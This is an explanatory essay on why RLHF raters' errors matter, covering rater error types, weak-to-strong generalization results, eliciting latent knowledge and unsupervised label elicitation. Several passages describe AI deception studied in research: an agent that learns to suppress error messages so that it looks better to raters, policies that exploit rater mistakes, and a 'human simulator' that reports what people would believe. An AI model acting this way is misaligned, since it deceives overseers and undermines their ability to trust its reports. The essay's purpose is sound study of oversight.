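Reviewing some professional work takes experts about a quarter as long as doing it. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on tasks from many occupations, records how long experts need to complete a task and how long they need to review a model's attempt. Lijo gives the averages as 404 minutes and 109 minutes, so reviewing four attempts takes longer than doing the task. A developer might still pay for this, because the trained model can do similar tasks many times. But one 109-minute review for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts whose answers InstructGPT's raters ranked would have taken about 60,000 hours, or 1,500 hours for each of the 40 contractors. Raters who review comparable tasks faster than the GDPval experts did miss some flaws.

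Researchers disagree about whether long code is still easier to check than to write. The Qwen Team, a Chinese developer of open models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this asymmetry "is reversing" for coding agents, because they now produce complex programs easily and checking those programs reliably has become harder than producing them. Tests cover only some of what a user wants, and expert review is accurate but too slow for use at training scale. The team considers building a faithful checker for long projects with loose specifications an open problem.

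OpenAI's experience with an automatic code reviewer is more encouraging. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that the reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, when the reviewer was given less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test also included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it excluded any too subtle for people to find.

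The disagreement is partly about what counts as checking. A reviewer can find a bug with just one good idea about what might be wrong, but confirming that a program does everything its user wanted means examining all of it. An RLHF comparison falls in between. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that picking the right answer from a list is easier than checking a single answer if the list is guaranteed to contain a right one, but RLHF raters have no such guarantee. If both programs have bugs, a rater who finds one in the first may choose the second only because its bug is harder to find.

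In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a post from December 2022, Leike used research claims as one example of something easier to judge than to produce. By his estimate, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes its authors more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet in one experiment, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike considered this very high, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the claims in the accepted papers were true. Reviewers generally take the reported results on trust, and they would have to repeat some of the work to check them.

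Raters may be unable to check research by AI agents without running new experiments. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, most of them built on language models. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. If a result comes from a system that lacks both, a rater can assess whether the write-up is plausible but would have to run a new experiment to find out whether the result holds.

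Extra effort doesn't help much in rating some advice, because the evidence does not exist yet. Leike's post gives nutritional supplements as a case where judging fails, because buyers cannot measure what is in the pills and can only take them and see how they feel. Poor products therefore stay on the market. A rater who compares two retirement plans or two treatments for back pain has even less evidence, because they must rate the plans years before either pays out and the treatments weeks before either could work.

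## Which rater errors cancel out and which are learned

A reward model learns from wrong labels as well as right ones, and how much the wrong ones harm it depends on whether anything in the responses predicts them. Misclicks and lapses of concentration are unrelated to the content of the responses, so they cancel out over many similar comparisons, and the model learns the choice raters usually make. It also learns shared errors, which raters make in the same direction on the same kind of case. If raters who have no time to look up citations regularly prefer the answer with more of them, the number of citations predicts their choices, and the model learns to reward extra citations.

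### Random errors flatten preferences

Suppose attentive raters would choose response A over response B with probability $p$, and lapses reverse a fraction $e$ of all choices. The share of labels that favor A is then

$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when $p$ is. If attentive raters would choose A 95% of the time and lapses reverse one choice in five, 77% of the labels still favor A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap shrinks from about 2.9 to 1.2, but A still has the higher reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly proves that a reward model that predicts noisy annotations well will, with high probability, also rank responses by their true rewards, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

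Random errors still weaken the signal. In this example it is 0.6 times as strong as it would be without lapses, so the developer needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure which response raters prefer. The reward gaps are also smaller relative to the KL penalty, so the policy moves less unless the developer lowers $\beta$.

The same factor appears in training with automatic checks. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable checkers, mistakes that depend only on whether an answer is right multiply the training signal by one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. With both rates at 20%, the factor is again 0.6.

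### Two groups of raters with the same accuracy

Two groups of raters can both be right on 70% of comparisons but make different kinds of errors. Raters in the first group err at random, on 30% of every kind of pair. Raters in the second group can check three quarters of the pairs and are right on 90% of those. Something misleads them on the remaining quarter, and they are right on only 10% of those. Their overall accuracy is therefore $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.

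| | Random errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five raters is right | 84% | 75% |
| Reward model with unlimited data is right | 100% | 75% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 82% |

If each rater is right 70% of the time and errors are random, a majority of 11 raters is right 92% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98%. A reward model can get the same benefit from a single label per pair, because it pools labels across similar pairs. With enough data, it ranks every pair correctly and is more accurate than any of the raters.

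When raters share errors, the accuracy of a five-rater majority vote is already within half a point of its limit. Adding raters corrects the remaining mistakes on pairs people can check, but makes the labels worse on pairs they can't, where a majority of five is right less than 1% of the time. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of pair ends up right on all the pairs people can check and wrong on all the others.

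A reward model that could not tell the comparisons that fool people from the others would do better. It would in effect learn from a single pool in which 70% of the labels were right, and it would rank every pair correctly. Whether a shared error survives training therefore depends on the learner as well as the raters, and a more capable learner may be better at recognizing the cases that fool people.

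The result also depends on raters doing worse than chance on the pairs they cannot check. If they guessed at random, their labels would carry no information, and the reward model's accuracy on those pairs would depend on easy-to-hard generalization from the pairs raters could check.

Raters with shared errors also agree with one another far more often, so a developer who judged label quality by agreement would prefer them.

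Reinforcement learning can make shared errors more harmful, because the policy affects how often they occur. As *Checking the Checkers* explains, a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, but it cannot learn to trigger a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments with checkers that consistently gave the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Training slowed, stopped improving or collapsed depending on the type of error, so the checker's overall error rate was not enough to predict the outcome. Policies trained on real raters' approval have also learned to exploit the raters' mistakes.

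### Experiments with different kinds of error

Burns and colleagues found that strong students mostly outperformed their weak supervisors, and they tested in an appendix how much this depended on the kind of mistakes the supervisors made. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized language model computed for a set of science questions. The weak supervisors had access to only some of the features and the student had all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were right, which means it had copied some of the mistakes.

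The researchers then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels. The student reached roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, so training had removed the added noise and kept the supervisor's own mistakes. This is close to what the 70% example predicts for a mixture of random and shared errors.

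In a further experiment with whole language models and more tasks, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each task, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. In one set, the wrong labels were random. In the others, they fell on the longest questions, the shortest ones, those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students copied them quickly, since length is easy to detect. With a real weak model's errors, the student often became more accurate at first and then began to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that it is trivial to choose errors that students overcome, but that random flips are very unlike the mistakes people would make.

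The most extreme test made copying as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's label as someone's opinion, then asked for the model's own. The labels were no less accurate than before, but average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With a variant of training that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, PGR fell from about 0.8 to an average of 0.046, with large differences between tasks.

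EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the main experiments with open models, gives a Bayesian interpretation. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb, which predict them better, than for the truth. The student can still end up closer to the truth if its pretraining gave the truth a higher prior probability. On this view, additional labels eventually outweigh that prior and favor the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues likewise expect a student fitted to unlimited weak labels to imitate its supervisor perfectly. More data therefore helps against random errors but can do harm when errors are shared.

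### The human simulator

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. They warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Pretraining on human text makes a model good at predicting what people think and say, whereas nobody had pretrained the students to predict a small language model's answers. A model trained on human judgments might therefore become what researchers call a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe even when its own information indicates otherwise.

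The term "human simulator" comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. *ARC's first technical report*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's standard example is a system that guards a diamond and answers questions about it. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. As *ELK prize results* explains, a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out, would answer that the diamond is gone. A human simulator would answer that it is still there, because a person looking at the picture would think so. Whenever the camera works and the person understands the picture, the two give the same answers, so training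 on such cases does not favor either.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives two reasons why training might produce the simulator. First, a model that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability, but it may need new machinery to translate its own knowledge into words. Second, if the training labels contain predictable errors, the simulator fits them better. For the raters with shared errors above, a model that always chose the better response would match 70% of their labels, while a model that predicted their choices would match 90%, because it would also predict the wrong ones. If the errors were random, the truthful model would still match 70%, and no other model could do better.

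*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a version of this for agents that do as well as possible on the training objective under any change to their environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the evaluator. A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a simulator if the method doesn't favor some equally good agents over others. The paper's example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, they don't determine whether the model learns to recognize correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. The difference appears only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

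The second theorem establishes a risk but not its probability. Real training favors some solutions over others that are equally good, and much of the optimism about generalization depends on this. According to *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to make capable models report honestly. The first theorem does not depend on which solutions training favors, but it assumes an agent that fully exploits its evaluator's mistakes, whereas the students in the 2023 experiments copied only some of their supervisors' mistakes.

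Designing a training method that rules out the simulator has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for such a method. One proposal was to reward models whose answers change with what really happened, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same. The center considered this insufficient because a simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the picture. Its answers would then vary without becoming more truthful.

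The stated goal of a reward model is to simulate people. It can be more accurate than its raters where they share an error only if it fits their labels imperfectly.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The hacked camera is an extreme case of a common situation, in which raters judge a result without seeing everything that led to it. A chatbot may have read web pages that the rater never opens, and a coding agent may produce a log too long to read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes RLHF in such cases. The rater in its model sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the response with the higher expected value under that belief. This rater reasons correctly from the available information, apart from the random inconsistency that the Bradley–Terry formula allows. Even so, the reward model learns to score events by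 how good they look to the rater, and RLHF favors the policy that looks best.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An agent that shows its errors earns 0.5 points on average, and one that hides them earns 0. After a hidden failure the log contains nothing about the software, so the rater has to guess whether the agent failed or never tried. A trusting rater who gives hidden failure a 10% chance values the empty log at −0.6. To this rater, an agent that hides its errors appears to earn

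$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 2.7$$

so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. If the rater thought hidden failure had a 90% chance, the same agent would appear to earn 0.3, and RLHF would favor showing errors.

Raters' suspicion can cause a different problem. Another agent in the paper can either install software quietly or print a long log that raters would rather not read. If raters suspect the agent skipped the installation when it prints no log, RLHF trains it to print one.

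Lang and colleagues describe two behaviors that can make a policy look better to the rater than the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads the rater to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, the policy gives up some real value so that the rater underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and the policy that looks best is not the best one, that policy must show at least one of these behaviors.

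Adding more raters would not prevent this if they all had the same information. A developer could instead build the raters' beliefs into the reward model. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs, a developer may still be unable to tell exactly what the raters want. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons cannot show how much raters would mind the suppression in itself.

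### Whether averaging counts as weak-to-strong generalization

A model that removes its raters' random errors becomes more accurate than they are, which fits the definition of weak-to-strong generalization. But it need not have started out more capable than they were. *Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), gives an example from chess. They trained small models from scratch to predict the next move in human games, limiting each training set to players below a certain rating. The models received no other information about chess and no reward for winning. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

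The gain depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. A model that samples moves in proportion to its predictions reproduces the mixture of players it learned from, including their blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this setting, such a model cannot outperform the best of those players. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a majority vote. In one model's games, this raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. RLHF has a similar effect. If a reward model has learned that raters prefer one kind of response 70% of the time, reinforcement learning can make the policy produce it much more often than that.

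Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The higher-rated group's moves were less varied, which is consistent with this. Those players mostly share the same gaps in understanding, so a vote among them cannot fill those gaps.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "skill denoising" from two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In skill selection, people write more about what they know well, so the model learns law mostly from lawyers. In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from different people to answer questions that none of them could. The paper's test of denoising used 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts, and the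 model trained on them answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was still the most common. A comparison of two responses has only one wrong answer, so if raters are right 20% of the time on some kind of pair, the reward model learns the wrong choice. Abreu and colleagues also caution that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

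Denoising arguably should count as weak-to-strong generalization, because in both cases the trained model is right where its supervisor was wrong. PGR does not distinguish them either. In the 70% example with random errors, a student that reached a ceiling of 100% would have a PGR of 1. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite weak-to-strong generalization as further evidence that models can substantially improve on the experts who generate their data.

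The argument against calling this weak-to-strong training is that denoising does not require a strong student. The chess models started with no knowledge of the game, and counting votes would correct the raters' random errors without any neural network, because the labels taken together already contained the right answers. Zhang and colleagues say that their results give no evidence of models finding solutions that human experts could not.

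The narrower definition is more useful for the argument about RLHF, because averaging does not help on prompts where most raters make the same mistake. It also suggests that the raters' pooled vote is a better comparison than the average rater. In the sandwiching experiment with exam questions, a weighted vote of four people working alone reached 66%, so a model that learned from their answers and scored 65% would have beaten the average participant without showing more knowledge than the group had. In the example with shared errors, pooling can reach at most 75%. A model that scored 80% would have to be right on at least a fifth of the pairs that raters could not check, even though 90% of its training labels for those pairs were wrong.

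## Strong models trained on labels from weaker ones

If a model is right where most of its raters make the same mistake, it must be drawing on knowledge from elsewhere, most likely its pretraining. Burns and colleagues measured how much of this knowledge weak labels can bring out. One of their three tests used the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, so it is closer to RLHF than most experiments of this kind.

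### The 2023 experiments

All the models shared the general architecture and pretraining data of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest, and none had gone through post-training.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. A small model trained on correct answers to half of the questions, then gave a probability for each answer in the other half. The student learned from those probabilities. In the chess test, models had to find the best first move in a puzzle, and students learned from 50,000 moves picked by a weaker model. In the reward-modeling test, models had to predict which of two responses a rater had preferred.

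The simplest method, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, trains the student on the weak labels as if they were correct. Ordinary reward-model training treats raters' choices the same way, so the naive results are the ones to compare with production systems.

| Task | PGR with naive training | With a stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
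| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

On seven representative datasets of language tasks, the researchers put five correctly answered examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, as one would expect if labels for these tasks mainly elicit abilities the models already have.

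Bootstrapping, which trains a series of progressively larger models, each on labels from the one before, improved results in chess. A small model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labeled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

### Relying less on the weak labels

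The largest improvement came from letting the student disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits a target. The student's probability of "yes" is $f$, the weak label is $f_w$, and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Minimizing $L$ is equivalent to training the student toward the target $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student gives it 40%, so $\hat f = 0$. With $\alpha = 0$, the target is 0.8, and training raises the student's probability of "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, and training lowers it.

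For the largest students, the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, the target always falls on the same side as the student's current prediction, whatever the weak label. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early, when they establish what the task is. After that, the student trains mainly on its own predictions.

This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students, and had little effect or did some harm when student and supervisor were close in size. A student with a high PGR can still perform far below its potential. Burns and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically performed between GPT-3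 and GPT-3.5.

Students with much weaker supervisors often began to lose accuracy before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling and 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels, so Burns and colleagues count it as cheating. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out rater choices has the same problem, because the test shows when the model best predicts raters, and by then it may have passed the point where it best recognized good answers.

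The most useful method for reward modeling was an extra round of ordinary language-model training. Before learning any preferences, the student trained on the prompts and responses in the comparison data, without seeing which responses raters had preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 only when the researchers also stopped training at the point where the student did best on the true labels. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, in which case the student could have picked up clues from them about what good answers look like.

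Developers commonly start a reward model from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, so production training probably gets some of this benefit. It does not benefit from perfectly timed stopping. If the figures carried over to production, a PGR of 0.2 to 0.3 would be a better guess than 0.1.

The researchers tried discarding uncertain labels by training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. If raters are right more often than that, a developer would probably gain little by discarding the labels they are unsure of, at least if so few examples remained.

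A further experiment suggests that a student can learn more from weak labels than is apparent from its answers. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal features without changing them. A probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate with the original model and 78% accurate when the model had first been trained on weak labels. Fully fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to extract, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. A developer might use this finding by collecting many ordinary ratings and then a smaller number from experts.

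### What the reward-modeling result can show about RLHF

In the reward-modeling test, the "correct" labels were the preferences of OpenAI's human labelers. A small reward model learned from their choices and labeled new comparisons, and a large one, the student, learned from those labels. The strong ceiling was a large reward model trained directly on the human choices. A PGR of 1 would therefore have meant that the student predicted the labelers' preferences as well as a reward model from ordinary RLHF. The test could not show a reward model surpassing the human labelers, because every disagreement with them counted as a mistake.

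It could even give a student a lower score for being right. In the earlier example of raters with shared errors, a perfectly accurate model matched 70% of their labels, and a simulator of the raters matched 90%. If a small supervisor matched 65%, the perfectly accurate student would have a PGR of only $5/25 = 0.2$. Nothing indicates that this happened at OpenAI, but a low score on such a test does not rule out generalization toward the truth.

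Random labeler lapses would not have this effect, because they would shrink every difference in the PGR formula by the same factor, which would cancel.

The experiment also stopped before reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues aimed for an accurate reward model and left for future work whether it would stay reliable when a policy was optimized against it. Optimization pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates, so two reward models with the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons could still produce different policies.

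If production nevertheless resembles this test, the low PGR can be interpreted in at least three ways. One is that production models are under-elicited. The reward model would mostly learn what raters can recognize, so training would never bring out some of the policy's knowledge of good answers. Burns and colleagues similarly warn that RLHF without new techniques will probably scale poorly to future models beyond human level. If production models were already under-elicited on a large share of prompts, better training methods should clearly improve them using the same rater data.

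Raters might instead be accurate enough that little generalization is needed. If their labels are within two points of the ceiling, a model that recovers none of the gap loses at most two points. This fits Leike's view that people can usually still judge a chatbot's answers. Better methods would then help mainly on the prompts where raters fail, and might hardly change the overall score.

Small models may also be such poor stand-ins for people that the number is weak evidence about either. A small reward model makes mistakes because its abilities are limited, whereas a rater may understand the request perfectly but not have ten minutes to look something up.

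### Small models as stand-ins for human raters

Burns and colleagues say their experiments may be too optimistic, because a model may be able to simulate people more easily than it can simulate a small language model. This is one of the two main differences they name between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models. It also applies to current RLHF, since models are trained on a great deal of text by people who share their raters' misconceptions.

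The other difference, which they call pretraining leakage, is where the student's knowledge comes from. GPT-4 had very probably read simple science questions like those in the tests, with answers by people who knew the subject. A superhuman model might have abilities that no text demonstrates, and those could be harder to elicit. This matters much less for present-day RLHF. When a generalist rater judges a medical answer, the model has read textbooks and papers by doctors, so its advantage comes from human writing, as it did in the experiments.

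Burns and colleagues ran a small image recognition test to check whether leakage was necessary. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labeled 56.6% of the pictures correctly. The student was a simple classifier using features from a newer network that had learned from images without labels. It reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.4. So a student can beat its supervisor on a task whose answers never appeared in its pretraining, although recognizing objects is very different from judging an argument.

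It is also debatable whether imitation is a failure in reward modeling. People who state their preferences may want a model to adopt them rather than replace them with others it considers correct. The experiment is a better analogy for cases where people know what outcome they want but cannot tell which response leads to it. But then a developer who knew that raters were choosing almost at random would presumably stop collecting their choices and describe the desired outcome to the model in words.

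Developers may not know when raters are wrong, because raters can be confident in their mistakes, as the sandwiching participants sometimes were. Describing the goal to the model doesn't always work either. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, pretrained Llama 3 models with a carefully optimized prompt often did no better than chance at judging truthfulness, solutions to math problems and helpfulness. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models follow descriptions much better.

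### When a student must improve on its supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student has to be more accurate than its supervisor. Their setting is a task with numerical answers, such as predicting a quality score, where error means the average squared difference from the true score. The result is

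$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The reason is easiest to see for a student that predicts scores as a weighted sum of fixed features from its pretraining. Suppose some choice of weights would give the true scores. Training then reproduces only the part of the supervisor's mistakes that the features can express, and the remaining part is the misfit. If raters give long responses an extra point and the student has a feature for length, it learns to add the point. If their scores also depend on how tired they were, the student doesn't learn that effect because none of its features captures it.

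The proof requires that the student find the best available fit to the weak labels and that the true scores be among the functions it can learn. Those functions must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Convexity holds when only the last layer of a network is trained, but generally not when the whole network is. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have limited data. It adds error terms that shrink as the approximation improves and the amount of data grows. In their experiments, the actual gain was close to the misfit.

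Reward models learn from comparisons and do not minimize squared error, so the theorem applies to RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is not very encouraging, because a student with richer features can reproduce more of its supervisor's mistakes, which reduces both the misfit and the guaranteed gain. If a model could predict its raters perfectly, the misfit would be zero, and the theorem would guarantee only that the model was no worse than the raters.

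A strong student can outperform its weak teacher even without pretrained knowledge. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, using simple networks whose first layer is random and never changes. The student has many more units in that layer than the teacher, and can outperform it if training stops early. But the student's error can be no smaller than roughly the square of the teacher's. If an uninformed guess has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error around 0.01, and a teacher close to chance could not produce a good student.

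*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025), another theoretical paper, also finds that early stopping matters. When data is plentiful, a student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training and can then get worse. Burns and colleagues observed the same pattern in GPT-4-family models.

None of these results implies that more weak labels would eventually lead a student to the truth. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) treats briefly training a pretrained model on weak labels as mixing two biased sources, the pretrained model and the weak supervisor. Suppose the pretrained model overestimates some quantity by 2 and the supervisor overestimates it by 1. Any weighted average of the two overestimates it by between 1 and 2, however much data the developer collects. If the biases had opposite signs, some mixture would be exactly right, but the developer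 would need to know the true value to find that mixture.

### Replications and methods that bypass the supervisor

EleutherAI replicated the work with open models and found a positive PGR on every language dataset except four, where all the models were nearly perfect. It also proposed having the trained student relabel its training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor on that data, the new labels are better than the old ones, and a copy that learned them exactly would do no worse than the first student.

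Later methods also make more use of what the strong model already knows. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report that some weak labels harm the student. They train a classifier to identify questions the strong model can answer by itself, use the model's own answers for those questions, and use refined weak labels for the rest. This beat the other methods they tested on three benchmarks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the strong model learn how to combine the outputs of several weak annotators, which could suit a company whose raters have different strengths. Neither method is the standard way to train a reward model, so their gains are better evidence of what production training could achieve than of what it achieves now.

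The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which does without a supervisor altogether, is called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model. It gives each possible set a score:

$$U = c\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I$$

The sum is large when the model can confidently predict each label $y_i$ from the others. $I$ counts contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the search can give every example the same label, because identical labels are very predictable.

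The search starts from eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it takes another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes still keeps the label, but less often as the search goes on. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

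The researchers then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels for the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Predicting an author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

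The pretrained models evidently already had nearly everything they needed for these tasks, and the labels did little more than indicate which question to answer. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods succeed by treating them as a form of regularization. They favor answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model, which has learned from more data than any set of labels contains. On this account the information comes from pretraining, so the methods could still select a misconception that fits well with the rest of what a model has learned. The TruthfulQA result is reassuring because its questions target common misconceptions.

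ICM fails when the model cannot infer what people want. The researchers built a set of poem comparisons in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A company's preferences about length, tone or when to refuse a request may be partly arbitrary in the same way. Raters can convey such preferences even if they know little about medicine or programming, and a model that learns them has not overcome any of its supervisors' mistakes.

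### Tests with labels from people

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having people with a third-grader's knowledge supervise the strongest available models. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes human supervision as the eventual aim. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a roughly similar experiment, in which the weak supervisors were adults working on a task that people do badly.

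The model had to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be by the man. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the pairs meant as training examples. A pretrained model reached about 80% when given either correct labels or ICM's labels. It scored lower with the 48 human-labeled examples in its prompt.

The human labels did not bring out an ability that the model clearly had, as one would expect if weak supervision leaves models under-elicited. But the test was severe, because labels that are right 53.8% of the time are hardly better than coin flips, and 48 examples are too few for random mistakes to cancel out. The researchers also prompted the model instead of training it. The experiment does not show what a model would learn from many thousands of labels by raters who are right 70% or 80% of the time.

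A second comparison is closer to RLHF. In the Alpaca dataset, each pair of responses to a request comes with one crowd worker's judgment of which is more helpful and harmless. A Llama 3 model trained on about 2,000 of these judgments agreed with the majority vote of four people on 65.5% of new pairs, while one trained on ICM's labels for the same data agreed on 68.0%. The model trained without human labels did slightly better, possibly because single judgments are noisy and the training set was small.

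Labels from GPT-4o gave 65.2%, almost the same as the crowd workers' labels. The researchers suggest that the human data in GPT-4o's post-training may limit its ability to judge helpfulness. This would be direct evidence of under-elicitation in a released model, but it rests on two similar numbers from one dataset. Other differences between GPT-4o's labels and ICM's could explain the result, and GPT-4o's labels also did worse on the tasks with known answers.

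### A production assistant without human labels

The same researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics, code and instruction following. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, scored both assistants.

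On average the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. The researchers suspect that production human labels are higher quality on these more clear-cut tasks.

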